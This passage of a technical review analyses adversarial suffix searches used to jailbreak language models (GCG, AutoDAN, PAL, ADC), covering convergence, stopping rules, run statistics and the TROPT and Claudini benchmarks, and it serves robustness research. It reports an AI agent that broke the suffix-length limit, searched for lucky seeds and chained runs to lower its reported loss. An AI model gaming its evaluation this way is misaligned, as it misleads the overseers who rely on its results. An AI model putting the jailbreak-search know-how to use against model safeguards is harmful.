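The proof also requires a fixed loss. *Speedbumps* (2026) searches for suffixes that interfere with speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to check. Its search replaces the current suffix only with one that scores strictly better, but it regenerates the scoring text at every iteration. One suffix can beat another on one text and lose to it on the next, so the search could in principle alternate between them. The same can happen in any search that samples new prompts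 at each step.

### Why the proof does not cover GCG

GCG's update rule does not use the incumbent's loss, so the loss can rise and an old suffix can return. The proof rules out both. *Breadth Beats Depth* defines its basic search step the same way. If the program discards copies of the incumbent, the suffix changes at every step, so the search can't settle on one.

Adding the current prompt to the candidates restores the proof for a fixed loss. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) applies GCG to a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It includes a test of a variant that forces the loss to keep falling.

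Such a variant will stop, but possibly short of the global optimum. *A Unified Markov Chain Approach to Analysing Randomised Search Heuristics* (2013) proves that a randomised search converges to the global optimum if and only if, from every non-optimal point, it has a chance of reaching a better one within a fixed number of steps. A search that accepts only improving single swaps does not meet this condition at AA. GCG with all four swaps does, because it reaches CC in two steps, but it must record the best suffix to avoid losing CC again.

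### What unlimited time guarantees

Pure random search follows the same formula as restarts. If each of N draws has probability p of being good enough, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

which tends to 1 for any p above zero. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019), a review, gives a more general formula in which p can differ from draw to draw. *A New Scope and Domain Measure Comparison Method for Global Convergence Analysis* (2025) uses the same expression for evolutionary algorithms.

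*Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (Noonan and Zhigljavsky, 2022) derives that a random search needs about −ln γ / p draws to succeed with probability 1 − γ, where p is the chance that a single draw succeeds. A 99% chance of finding the single best of 10⁹⁰ suffixes therefore requires about 4.6 × 10⁹⁰ draws. Testing each suffix once would take less than a quarter as many tests, because random draws repeat suffixes. A run with 256,000 draws has a chance of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸⁵ of finding the best suffix.

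Success is more likely if many suffixes are good enough, but an even chance of finding one in 256,000 draws would still require about one suffix in 370,000 to qualify.

The guarantee is also weak evidence of a method's quality. Noonan and Zhigljavsky state a version in which each draw can depend on everything the search has seen. It requires only that the draws' lowest possible probabilities of hitting the target sum to infinity. Adding one uniformly random suffix to GCG's 512 candidates at each step and recording the best result would therefore produce a search that provably finds the global minimum. In any practical run, it would perform almost exactly like ordinary GCG.

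The search still converges if the random draws become rarer, with probability 1/j at step j, because these probabilities have an infinite sum. Noonan and Zhigljavsky calculate that, with this schedule, it could take about 10²³⁸ draws to have a 90% chance of coming within 0.1 of the best point in a three-dimensional unit cube. Logarithmic cooling can also be extremely slow.

### The cost of checking every swap

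A single-swap local optimum is easier to verify. Testing every single-token swap in a 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes about 640,000 evaluations, or 2.5 times as many as a GCG run of 500 steps with 512 candidates per step. Doing this once at the end of a search is practical. Zou and colleagues call testing all swaps "not feasible", which is true if the search has to do it at every step. With Qwen-2.5's larger vocabulary, one check would take about three million evaluations, or nearly 12 times as many as the same GCG run.

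If the check finds an improvement, the search can continue from the better suffix, but any later check has to start from the beginning because the results for the old suffix don't apply to the new one.

Checking only some of the swaps takes fewer evaluations but can miss those that would lower the loss. If 28 of the 640,000 swaps would lower it, testing a random tenth of all swaps would miss all 28 about 5% of the time. Testing only the swaps on GCG's lists takes no more evaluations than ten ordinary steps, but leaves the other 99% untested. Even testing every swap wouldn't reveal that AA is a trap.

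### Stopping rules in use

Few searches carry out such a check. Most run for a fixed number of steps or use a rule based on the recent losses.

#### Comparing two windows

In TAO-Attack, Xu and colleagues count the search as converged if the average loss over the last five iterations differs by less than 0.0015 from the average over the previous five. The run then continues with the next of three refusal texts that the search is trying to suppress. It returns to the earlier texts later, so detecting convergence too early does little harm.

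It would cost more if the rule ended the search. Take a version of GCG that accepts only improvements, and suppose that exactly one of the 5,120 listed swaps would lower the loss. Ten steps make 5,120 random draws, which all miss that swap with probability

(1 − 1/5,120)⁵¹²⁰ ≈ 37%.

The loss then stays exactly the same for ten steps, and the rule ends the search even though a single swap from the lists would give a better suffix. Waiting for 30 steps without improvement would lower the risk of missing such a swap to 5%. Waiting longer does not help if the useful swap is not on the lists.

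A slow decline can also look like a plateau. The centres of the two windows are five steps apart, so the rule does not detect a steady fall of less than 0.0003 per step. Such a fall could add up to almost 0.15 over 500 steps.

Whether a search counts as converged also depends on the length of the windows. When GCG alternates between AC and CC, with losses of 2.6 and 0.5, consecutive five-step windows average 1.34 and 1.76, so the rule never applies. With four-step windows, both averages are 1.55, and the same search counts as converged.

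A search can instead respond to a plateau by changing its behaviour. Some methods designed by AI agents in *Claudini* use "patience-based perturbation", which disturbs the suffix after a long stretch without progress.

#### A loss threshold

A search can also stop once the loss falls below a fixed value. The suffix is then good enough, but a better one may still exist. A total loss of 0.1 means the model produces the whole target about 90% of the time. But many programs report the average loss per token, and an average of 0.1 over a 20-token target means a total of 2, or a probability of about 14%. If no suffix can reach the threshold, the search never stops.

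*GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* uses a moving threshold, set at the tenth-highest loss seen so far, and checks whether prompts within that threshold work. This saves some of the computation needed to generate answers, but the threshold depends on which suffixes the search has tried.

A low loss on one prompt can also be a poor predictor of the loss on others. In a test against an OpenAI safety classifier, *Claudini* optimised on a single query and evaluated on 40 others.

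| Method | Loss on the single query | Loss on the other 40 |
|---|---|---|
| TAO-Attack | 0.01 | 1.23 |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| Best method from the agents' second run | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Best method from the agents' first run | 0.30 | 0.37 |

A threshold of 0.05 on the single query would accept the three methods that do worst on the other queries and reject the two that do best.

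Zou and colleagues saw a related problem when they optimised one suffix on four models. In the second half of the run, the loss flattened out while the suffix's success rate on other models began to fall, so the best time to stop came before the loss had levelled off. *Speedbumps* deals with this by running for a fixed number of iterations, testing the suffix at intervals on separate validation prompts, and returning the suffix that did best on them.

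More steps can also lower the loss without raising the success rate. In *Snare* (2026), a paper on a defence against suffix searches, GCG's average loss kept falling slowly as the number of steps rose from 1,000 to 4,000, but its success rate stayed at 0%.

#### AutoDAN's repeated token

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, use a rule that comes with a convergence argument. (A separate method based on a genetic algorithm has the same name.) AutoDAN writes a readable prompt from left to right. At each new position, it starts with a random token and repeats these steps:

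1. Shortlist 512 tokens by combining the gradient with the probability that the model gives each token as the next word.
2. Add the current token to the shortlist if it isn't there already.
3. Score every token on the list exactly, and record the one with the highest score.
4. Draw the next current token at random, strongly favouring high scores.

The search moves to the next position as soon as a token comes top for the second time.

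The top score can fall from one iteration to the next, because the current token is the one drawn in step 4, which may not be the one that came top. Suppose "red" comes top with a score of 5, but the search draws "green", which scores 4. The gradient at "green" may produce a list without "red", on which the best token scores only 4.5. This contradicts Zhu and colleagues' argument that the process ends after at most |V| iterations. They reason that the top score can never fall because the current token is always on the list, so each new top token must be better than the last.

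The conclusion still holds, because every iteration that doesn't end the process adds a new token to the record of top tokens, and the vocabulary is finite. A repeat must therefore occur by iteration |V| + 1, whether or not the scores improve.

This proves only that the search stops. A token can rank first in both of the first two iterations, when the search has scored at most 1,026 tokens, or about 3% of a 32,000-token vocabulary. The published algorithm then adds the last token sampled, which may not be the top-ranked one. It also never revisits earlier positions, so the finished prompt may not be a single-swap local optimum. In practice, the rule usually stops the search at each position quickly. Zhu and colleagues report that success usually peaks within 50 tokens, or about 200 steps, which is about four iterations per token.

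### Reading best-so-far curves

Because GCG's loss can rise, researchers often plot the lowest loss found up to each step:

bₜ = min(ℓ(x₀), ℓ(x₁), …, ℓ(xₜ)).

The curve of the lowest loss found so far never rises, and it must eventually become flat because there are only finitely many suffixes. Its value at step t is the loss of the best suffix the researcher would have if the search stopped there. Where the curve is flat, it doesn't show whether the search is stuck at one suffix or still moving among worse ones, so it helps to plot the incumbent's loss as well.

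A long flat stretch in the loss curve is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. In pure random search, the best of N draws is equally likely to come at any point, so there is a 50% chance that the best loss doesn't improve in the second half of the run, however far the search is from the global minimum. On average, only about 13 of 256,000 draws improve on all earlier ones, and about half of those come in the first 400. GCG is not pure random search, but its improvements also become rarer as the loss falls.

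A curve also goes flat when a program stops early, and the flat part then shows only that the program has ended. In a benchmark by Ben-Tov and Sharif, some methods, including beam searches, stopped before using a tenth of the compute allowed.

Two curves can also represent different numbers of trials at the same point on the horizontal axis. *Claudini* compares 100 trials by an AI agent with Optuna, a program that tunes the settings of existing methods. At each trial number, Optuna's curve shows the best result across 25 methods, so by trial 100 it draws on 2,500 trials. The agent's curve still ends far lower. Optuna's best loss on the training targets kept falling while its loss on validation targets stalled, so even a falling curve may not mean that the method is improving.

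### Do repeated runs agree?

If two runs on the same problem end with different losses, the one with the higher loss has not found the global minimum. Matching losses are some evidence that both runs found it, but not proof, because both may have ended in the same local minimum. Two different AI agents in *Claudini* independently arrived at the same idea for a search method, and the paper suggests that this idea may itself be a local optimum.

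Searches are often run only three times, which is too few to estimate the spread well. *Breadth Beats Depth* reports one success rate as 40.8 ± 30.9%, the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way. In this case that is ±77 points, so the interval excludes almost no possible success rate. A standard deviation of 3.5 points would give an interval of about ±9 points.

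For success rates, the number of runs sets a limit on precision. If 45 independent runs succeed half the time, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 45) = 7.5 points,

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide on either side, or about ±15 points. A method with a true success rate of 50% could easily score 40% or 60%.

Ben-Tov and Sharif ran each method 45 times on each model, using 15 instructions with three seeds each. Runs on the same instruction are not independent, because a search on an easy instruction tends to succeed with every seed. If r is the correlation between such runs, the 45 runs are equivalent to 45/(1 + 2r) independent ones.

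| Correlation between seeds | Equivalent independent runs | 95% interval at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | ±15 points |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | ±21 points |
| 1 | 15 | ±25 points |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of seeds on the same 15 instructions would only narrow the interval to ±18 points. Using 45 different instructions with one seed each would give a narrower interval. This limit applies if the aim is to predict success on new instructions. For a claim about those 15 instructions alone, the seeds are the only source of chance, so more seeds would keep narrowing the interval.

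Comparing methods on the same instructions removes some of this uncertainty, because a hard instruction is hard for all of them. To do this, Ben-Tov and Sharif rank 14 methods within each run by the lowest loss reached, then average the ranks. They treat two methods as significantly different if their average ranks differ by more than 1.48. The standard formula gives that threshold for 180 independent runs, 45 on each of four models. If the three seeds for an instruction always produced the same ranking, only 60 comparisons would be independent, and the threshold would rise to about 2.6.

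## Which methods do best at equal compute, and what does that say about robustness?

Most results so far come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with a few others, each paper using its own models, targets and budget. Two studies from 2026 reran many methods under a common compute limit. Ben-Tov and Sharif used their TROPT framework to compare 14 methods on targets typical of jailbreak tests, and *Claudini* compared 33 on targets made of random tokens.

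### TROPT's comparison on compliant answers

Ben-Tov and Sharif searched for 20-token suffixes that would make a model open its answer in a compliant way. They ran each method 180 times, using 15 instructions and three random seeds on each of four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Each run could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, roughly the compute of one original GCG run on these models.

Measuring compute in operations instead of minutes keeps differences in software efficiency out of the comparison. TROPT's version of GCG took about 60 minutes for 500 steps and *nanoGCG* took about 149 on the same type of graphics card, but they reached nearly the same average loss, 0.60 and 0.63.

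The table shows the leading methods, with ranks from 1 (best) to 14. PAL is a variant of GCG that can take its gradients from a stand-in model when the target's weights are secret, although here it took them from the target itself. RAL is PAL with the gradient replaced by random numbers, so its shortlists are random. The step counts are estimates that count a backward pass as two forward passes and assume that each method tests all its candidates.

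| Method | Basis of the shortlists | Candidates per step | Steps within the budget | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | 128 | about 2,000 | about 3 |
| MAC | Running average of gradients | 256 | about 1,000 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | about 500 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers | 32 | about 8,000 | about 5 |

HotFlip, which adopts candidates without first measuring their loss, came last by a significant margin. The relaxations PEZ and GBDA also did poorly, as did the beam searches.

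PAL beat GCG by more than the significance threshold of 1.48 ranks, but MAC did not. An earlier version of the paper, *An Open Framework for Unifying and Advancing Discrete Text Optimization* (2026), reported that both beat GCG significantly. It also described ranking the methods by their final loss, whereas the current version uses the lowest loss reached. That change would favour GCG, whose loss can rise during a run, and may explain why GCG's average rank improved from about 5 to about 4.5.

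Even PAL's lead over GCG barely exceeds the threshold, and no difference in the table would meet the stricter threshold of 2.6, which allows for seeds that always agree.

#### What RAL shows about the gradient

RAL roughly matches GCG without using a gradient, which agrees with the earlier tests of random proposals. But it trails PAL, its counterpart that uses a gradient, by about two ranks, which suggests that the gradient helps.

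Neither comparison isolates the effect of the gradient, because the methods also divide their compute differently. PAL tests four times as many candidates per step as RAL, and GCG tests 16 times as many. GCG's extra candidates may waste evaluations that RAL uses to make further progress, which could hide a benefit of the gradient. A cleaner test would run PAL with random shortlists and 128 candidates per step.

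The same problem affects the comparison of PAL, MAC and GCG, whose order matches the number of steps each can take. Ben-Tov and Sharif also combined PAL's 128 candidates with MAC's momentum in a hybrid called McPAL. In a separate ranking of 15 methods, McPAL had an average rank of 3.26, PAL 3.49 and MAC 4.03, with a threshold of 1.60. Momentum therefore added little, if anything, to a search that already took many small steps.

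#### Other budgets and another task

PAL also ranked first at three smaller budgets. The order of all 14 methods changed little when the budget fell to a third (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order) or to a tenth (0.91). It changed much more at a thirtieth (0.58).

That smallest budget allows GCG about 17 steps, too few to replace all 20 tokens of its random starting suffix, while RAL could take about 270. A method's rank at a small budget therefore depends heavily on how many candidates it tests per step, which the researcher can change.

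Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on embedding models, which search engines use to match passages with queries. Each method searched for text that would move a passage's embedding closer to a set of queries. The rank correlation with the first comparison was 0.94, and PAL, MAC and GCG again led, with average ranks of 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14. These ranks differ by less than the threshold of 2.03, so the test supports the broad order of the methods but does not separate the top three.

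### *Claudini*'s comparison on random tokens

*Claudini* used ten random tokens as the target so that the target's meaning would not affect the comparison, and it gave the model no text except the suffix. It also removed most jailbreak-specific parts of the methods, such as penalties for refusing. A method that relies on those parts can therefore do badly in this comparison and still be useful for jailbreaks.

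*Claudini* gave each run a budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs. It first ran the 33 methods at their default settings, then used Optuna to tune 25 of them on Qwen-2.5-7B, with five targets and 100 trials per method. It then tested the best 12 tuned versions on new targets, using that model and four others.

The reported losses seem to be averages per target token. A model that spread its probability evenly over Qwen-2.5's vocabulary would have a loss of 11.9 per token, or 119 for the whole string, and the worst methods score about 18, which is much closer to the per-token figure. If so, GCG's average loss of 4.43 over the five models corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% per token.

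#### What tuning changed

The table shows losses on the new targets for some of the tuned methods and for one of the two best methods that AI agents designed. I-GCG here is the method that changes how the gradient passes back through the model, not another method with the same name that combines several swaps.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B, default | Qwen-2.5-7B, tuned | Other four models, default | Other four models, tuned |
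|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.27 | 2.58 |
| MAC | 6.18 | 4.36 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 5.32 | 3.63 | 2.75 |
| TAO-Attack | 5.16 | 5.55 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 5.24 | 3.43 | 6.23 |
| Agent-designed method | – | 0.27 | – | 2.25 |

Tuning lowered GCG's average over all five models from 4.43 to 3.26, about the same as the best of the 33 methods at default settings (3.23). Comparing a tuned new method with GCG at its defaults could therefore show a large improvement that comes entirely from the tuning.

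Tuning can overfit to the model it uses. After ADC, the relaxation that gradually reduces the number of tokens in each mixture, was tuned on Qwen-2.5-7B, its loss fell sharply on that model but rose on each of the other four, which raised its five-model average from 4.47 to 6.03. Tuning can also overfit to the targets it uses. I-GCG's best trial had a loss of 1.41 on the five tuning targets and 2.24 on new targets for the same model.

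The two best agent-designed methods both had an average loss of 1.85 over the five models, compared with 2.51 for tuned I-GCG, but the gap varies a lot between models. On Llama-2-7B, the agent-designed method in the table reached 4.49, worse than GCG at its default settings (4.15) and much worse than tuned GCG (3.05). The agents also had an advantage because they developed their methods on three of the five models, while Optuna tuned the baselines on only one. But on Llama-3-8B, which neither the agents nor Optuna had used, the same agent-designed method reached 0.77, compared with 2.01 for the best tuned baseline.

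Several methods that beat GCG in their own papers did worse here at default settings. MAGIC averaged 5.18 and Faster-GCG about 10.8. The improvements may therefore not carry over to a new task, though this doesn't refute the original results, which used other targets and often other settings.

#### Random proposals on random targets

RAILS, a random local search whose basic form nearly matched GCG on Llama-2, averaged 13.0 in this test. The other gradient-free searches also did far worse than GCG, in contrast to RAL's result in TROPT.

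A likely reason is that a good suffix for a random string contains some of the string's own tokens. A token drawn at random from Qwen-2.5's vocabulary is one of the ten target tokens about once in 15,000 draws, so 256,000 random swaps would include only about 17 of them. The gradient scores the whole vocabulary at once and may pick out the target tokens. Many different words can push a model towards a compliant opening, so random draws are more likely to find a useful token when that is the target.

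One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, copied the target into the starting suffix and reached an average loss of 0.04 on new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B. *Claudini* left this shortcut out of the main comparison because it doesn't improve the search. But the result shows that suffixes with very low loss existed where GCG, at its default settings, ended at a loss of 7.62.

#### Restarts and perturbations

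The agents also tried to escape local optima. The table shows the lowest loss that several variants reached on the Qwen-2.5-7B training targets, and how many further versions changed only the settings.

| Variant | Further versions | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with several restarts and other additions | 1 | 5.24 |
| GCG with one start and some of the same additions | 1 | 4.15 |
| ADC, replacing the worst restart with a copy of the best | 0 | 1.57 |
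| ADC, returning to the best state before each perturbation | 5 | 0.90 |
| ADC, perturbing restarts that have stalled | 21 | 0.37 |
| Best ADC variant, without these mechanisms | 46 | 0.12 |

The best variant has no special way of escaping local minima, but it was also tuned the most. Loss falls steadily down the last four rows as the number of versions tried rises, so the table can't show whether perturbation helps. The last row isn't a search without restarts either, because ADC always optimises several suffixes in parallel, 16 by default.

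### Why the two studies rank relaxations differently

Relaxations do badly in TROPT, while the best methods in *Claudini* build on one. Much of this disagreement comes from which relaxations were tested. TROPT tested GBDA and PEZ, which also did badly in *Claudini*, with average losses of about 11.0 and 11.2. It did not test ADC or projected gradient descent, which roughly matched GCG in *Claudini* at default settings (4.47 and 4.44, against 4.43). Extensive redesign and tuning then moved ADC well ahead.

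The tasks also differ. TROPT excluded tokens with non-ASCII characters, and its GCG-style searches discarded suffixes that change when converted to text and back. *Claudini* put no such limits on its random-target searches. Restrictions may hurt a relaxation more than a discrete search, because a low-loss mixture is less useful if its highest-weighted tokens are not allowed.

Finally, TROPT averages ranks, while *Claudini* mainly averages losses. At default settings, ADC beat GCG on three of *Claudini*'s five models, so it would win a comparison of the two by average rank. But its average loss was slightly higher than GCG's because it did much worse on Llama-2-7B.

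### Does a lower loss mean more success?

To check whether the loss predicts success, Ben-Tov and Sharif gave the models each instruction followed by the suffix found for it, and had an automated judge score the answers. Ranking the 14 methods by loss and by judged success gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

This supports using the loss to separate good methods from bad ones, but the loss is less useful for ranking the methods at the top of the table. With 14 methods, a correlation of 0.90 means that a method's position typically differs by almost two places between the two lists, which is enough to reorder PAL, MAC and GCG.

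*Claudini* found the opposite pattern in its test on 40 new queries. TAO-Attack had a loss close to zero on the training query but succeeded on only 30% of the new ones. The two best agent-designed methods had higher training losses but succeeded on 80% and 75%. *Claudini* chose each of these two from about 100 versions by success on the same 40 queries, so their success rates are probably somewhat too high.

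The two findings are compatible, because TROPT measured loss and success on the same instructions. In *Claudini*'s test, the loss on the 40 new queries ranks the five methods in the same order as their success rates, so loss was a good guide to success when both came from the same queries. But a low loss on one query didn't mean a low loss on the others.

#### Ranking methods and choosing a suffix

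A correlation between methods' average losses and success rates also doesn't show which suffix to choose from a single run. In an invented example, three methods reach average losses of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and their suffixes work 60%, 40% and 20% of the time. The methods with lower loss succeed more often, but if low-loss and high-loss suffixes from the same method work equally often, choosing the lowest-loss suffix gains nothing. RAILS avoids this problem by checking stored suffixes against the model's actual answers.

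#### Success that does not come from the search

Ben-Tov and Sharif also kept the search method fixed, using MAC on Gemma-3-12B, and changed other parts of the task. They tested each suffix on 100 new instructions. Other loss functions did not consistently improve results in this test. Replacing the standard compliant opening with the start of a real answer, taken from a copy of the model that no longer refuses, raised the median success score by more than half.

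The biggest effect came from a handwritten template around the instruction. A fixed row of exclamation marks scored 2% on its own and 72% inside the template, without any search. Optimising the suffix inside the template added at most about six points. Without the 72% baseline, a reader could credit the search with nearly all of the success.

### What a failed search says about a model

A search that finds a working suffix shows that the model is vulnerable to it, but a search can fail either because no such suffix exists or because the search missed it. A failed search is therefore stronger evidence of robustness when the search method is better at finding such suffixes.

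Suppose there is a 50% chance that a working suffix exists. If the search finds existing suffixes 90% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to 9%. If it finds them only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 47%, which is almost no evidence of robustness. Further runs of the same method may add little, because they can all fail for the same reason.

This problem already affected early work on defences. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity. It caught essentially all of GCG's suffixes, which are mostly gibberish. They then added perplexity to GCG's loss to favour suffixes that read more naturally. As the weight on perplexity rose, GCG's success fell to about the level of requests with no suffix.

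Jain and colleagues attributed the difficulty partly to weak optimisers for text and left open whether stronger ones would defeat the defence. With the same weight on perplexity, their 10-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time and their 20-token suffixes only 32%. A longer suffix gives the search more options, so its lower success may reflect a harder search problem rather than a more robust model.

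They also proposed limiting attackers by the number of model evaluations, and allowed 513,000 evaluations across two models, the same as the original GCG attack. At that budget, GCG used 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers. A defence that makes the search require much more computation can therefore be useful even if a working suffix still exists. The claim that the defence works then applies only to a particular search and budget, and a better search can overturn it.

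Later search methods performed better at a fixed compute budget. The agent-designed methods in *Claudini* reached lower losses than existing methods on random targets and also outperformed them against models built or trained for safety. *Claudini* argues that researchers should treat attacks designed and tuned by AI agents as the minimum test for any new defence. Each agent run needs a moderate amount of computing, five A100 graphics cards. However, passing such a test only shows that a defence withstands the searches the agent found.

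Researchers can estimate a search's chance of finding a suffix by giving it a problem with a known solution. In *Claudini*, for example, some targets are random strings that a suffix can produce by copying them. If GCG can't find a good suffix for these, its failure on another target is weak evidence that no solution exists. A planted backdoor trigger could also provide a known solution. Neither test gives the exact chance of success on a real defence, which may be easier or harder to search.

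### What a credible evaluation reports

The compute budget needs to include the FLOPs or loss evaluations per run, the number of seeds and restarts, and the suffix length. In one *Claudini* experiment, an agent that had run out of real improvements lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky seeds and started each run from the previous run's best suffix. The reported training loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but results on held-out queries did not improve. Each run appeared to stay within the compute limit, but the final suffix depended on all the earlier runs.

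An evaluation should state how many settings the researchers tried when tuning each method, and on which models and targets. If they tuned only the defence or only the new attack, the comparison favours that side. To support a claim of robustness, they should tune the search against the defended model and then test the chosen settings on new cases.

Success rates mean little unless researchers name the judge, as the experiment with T-GCG showed. Researchers should also say whether they judged the last suffix, the one with the lowest loss, or one chosen by checking the model's answers. If they allowed several attempts per case, they should also report the success rate for a single attempt. They should report results on held-out cases alongside the training loss, and include a baseline that uses the same template without search.
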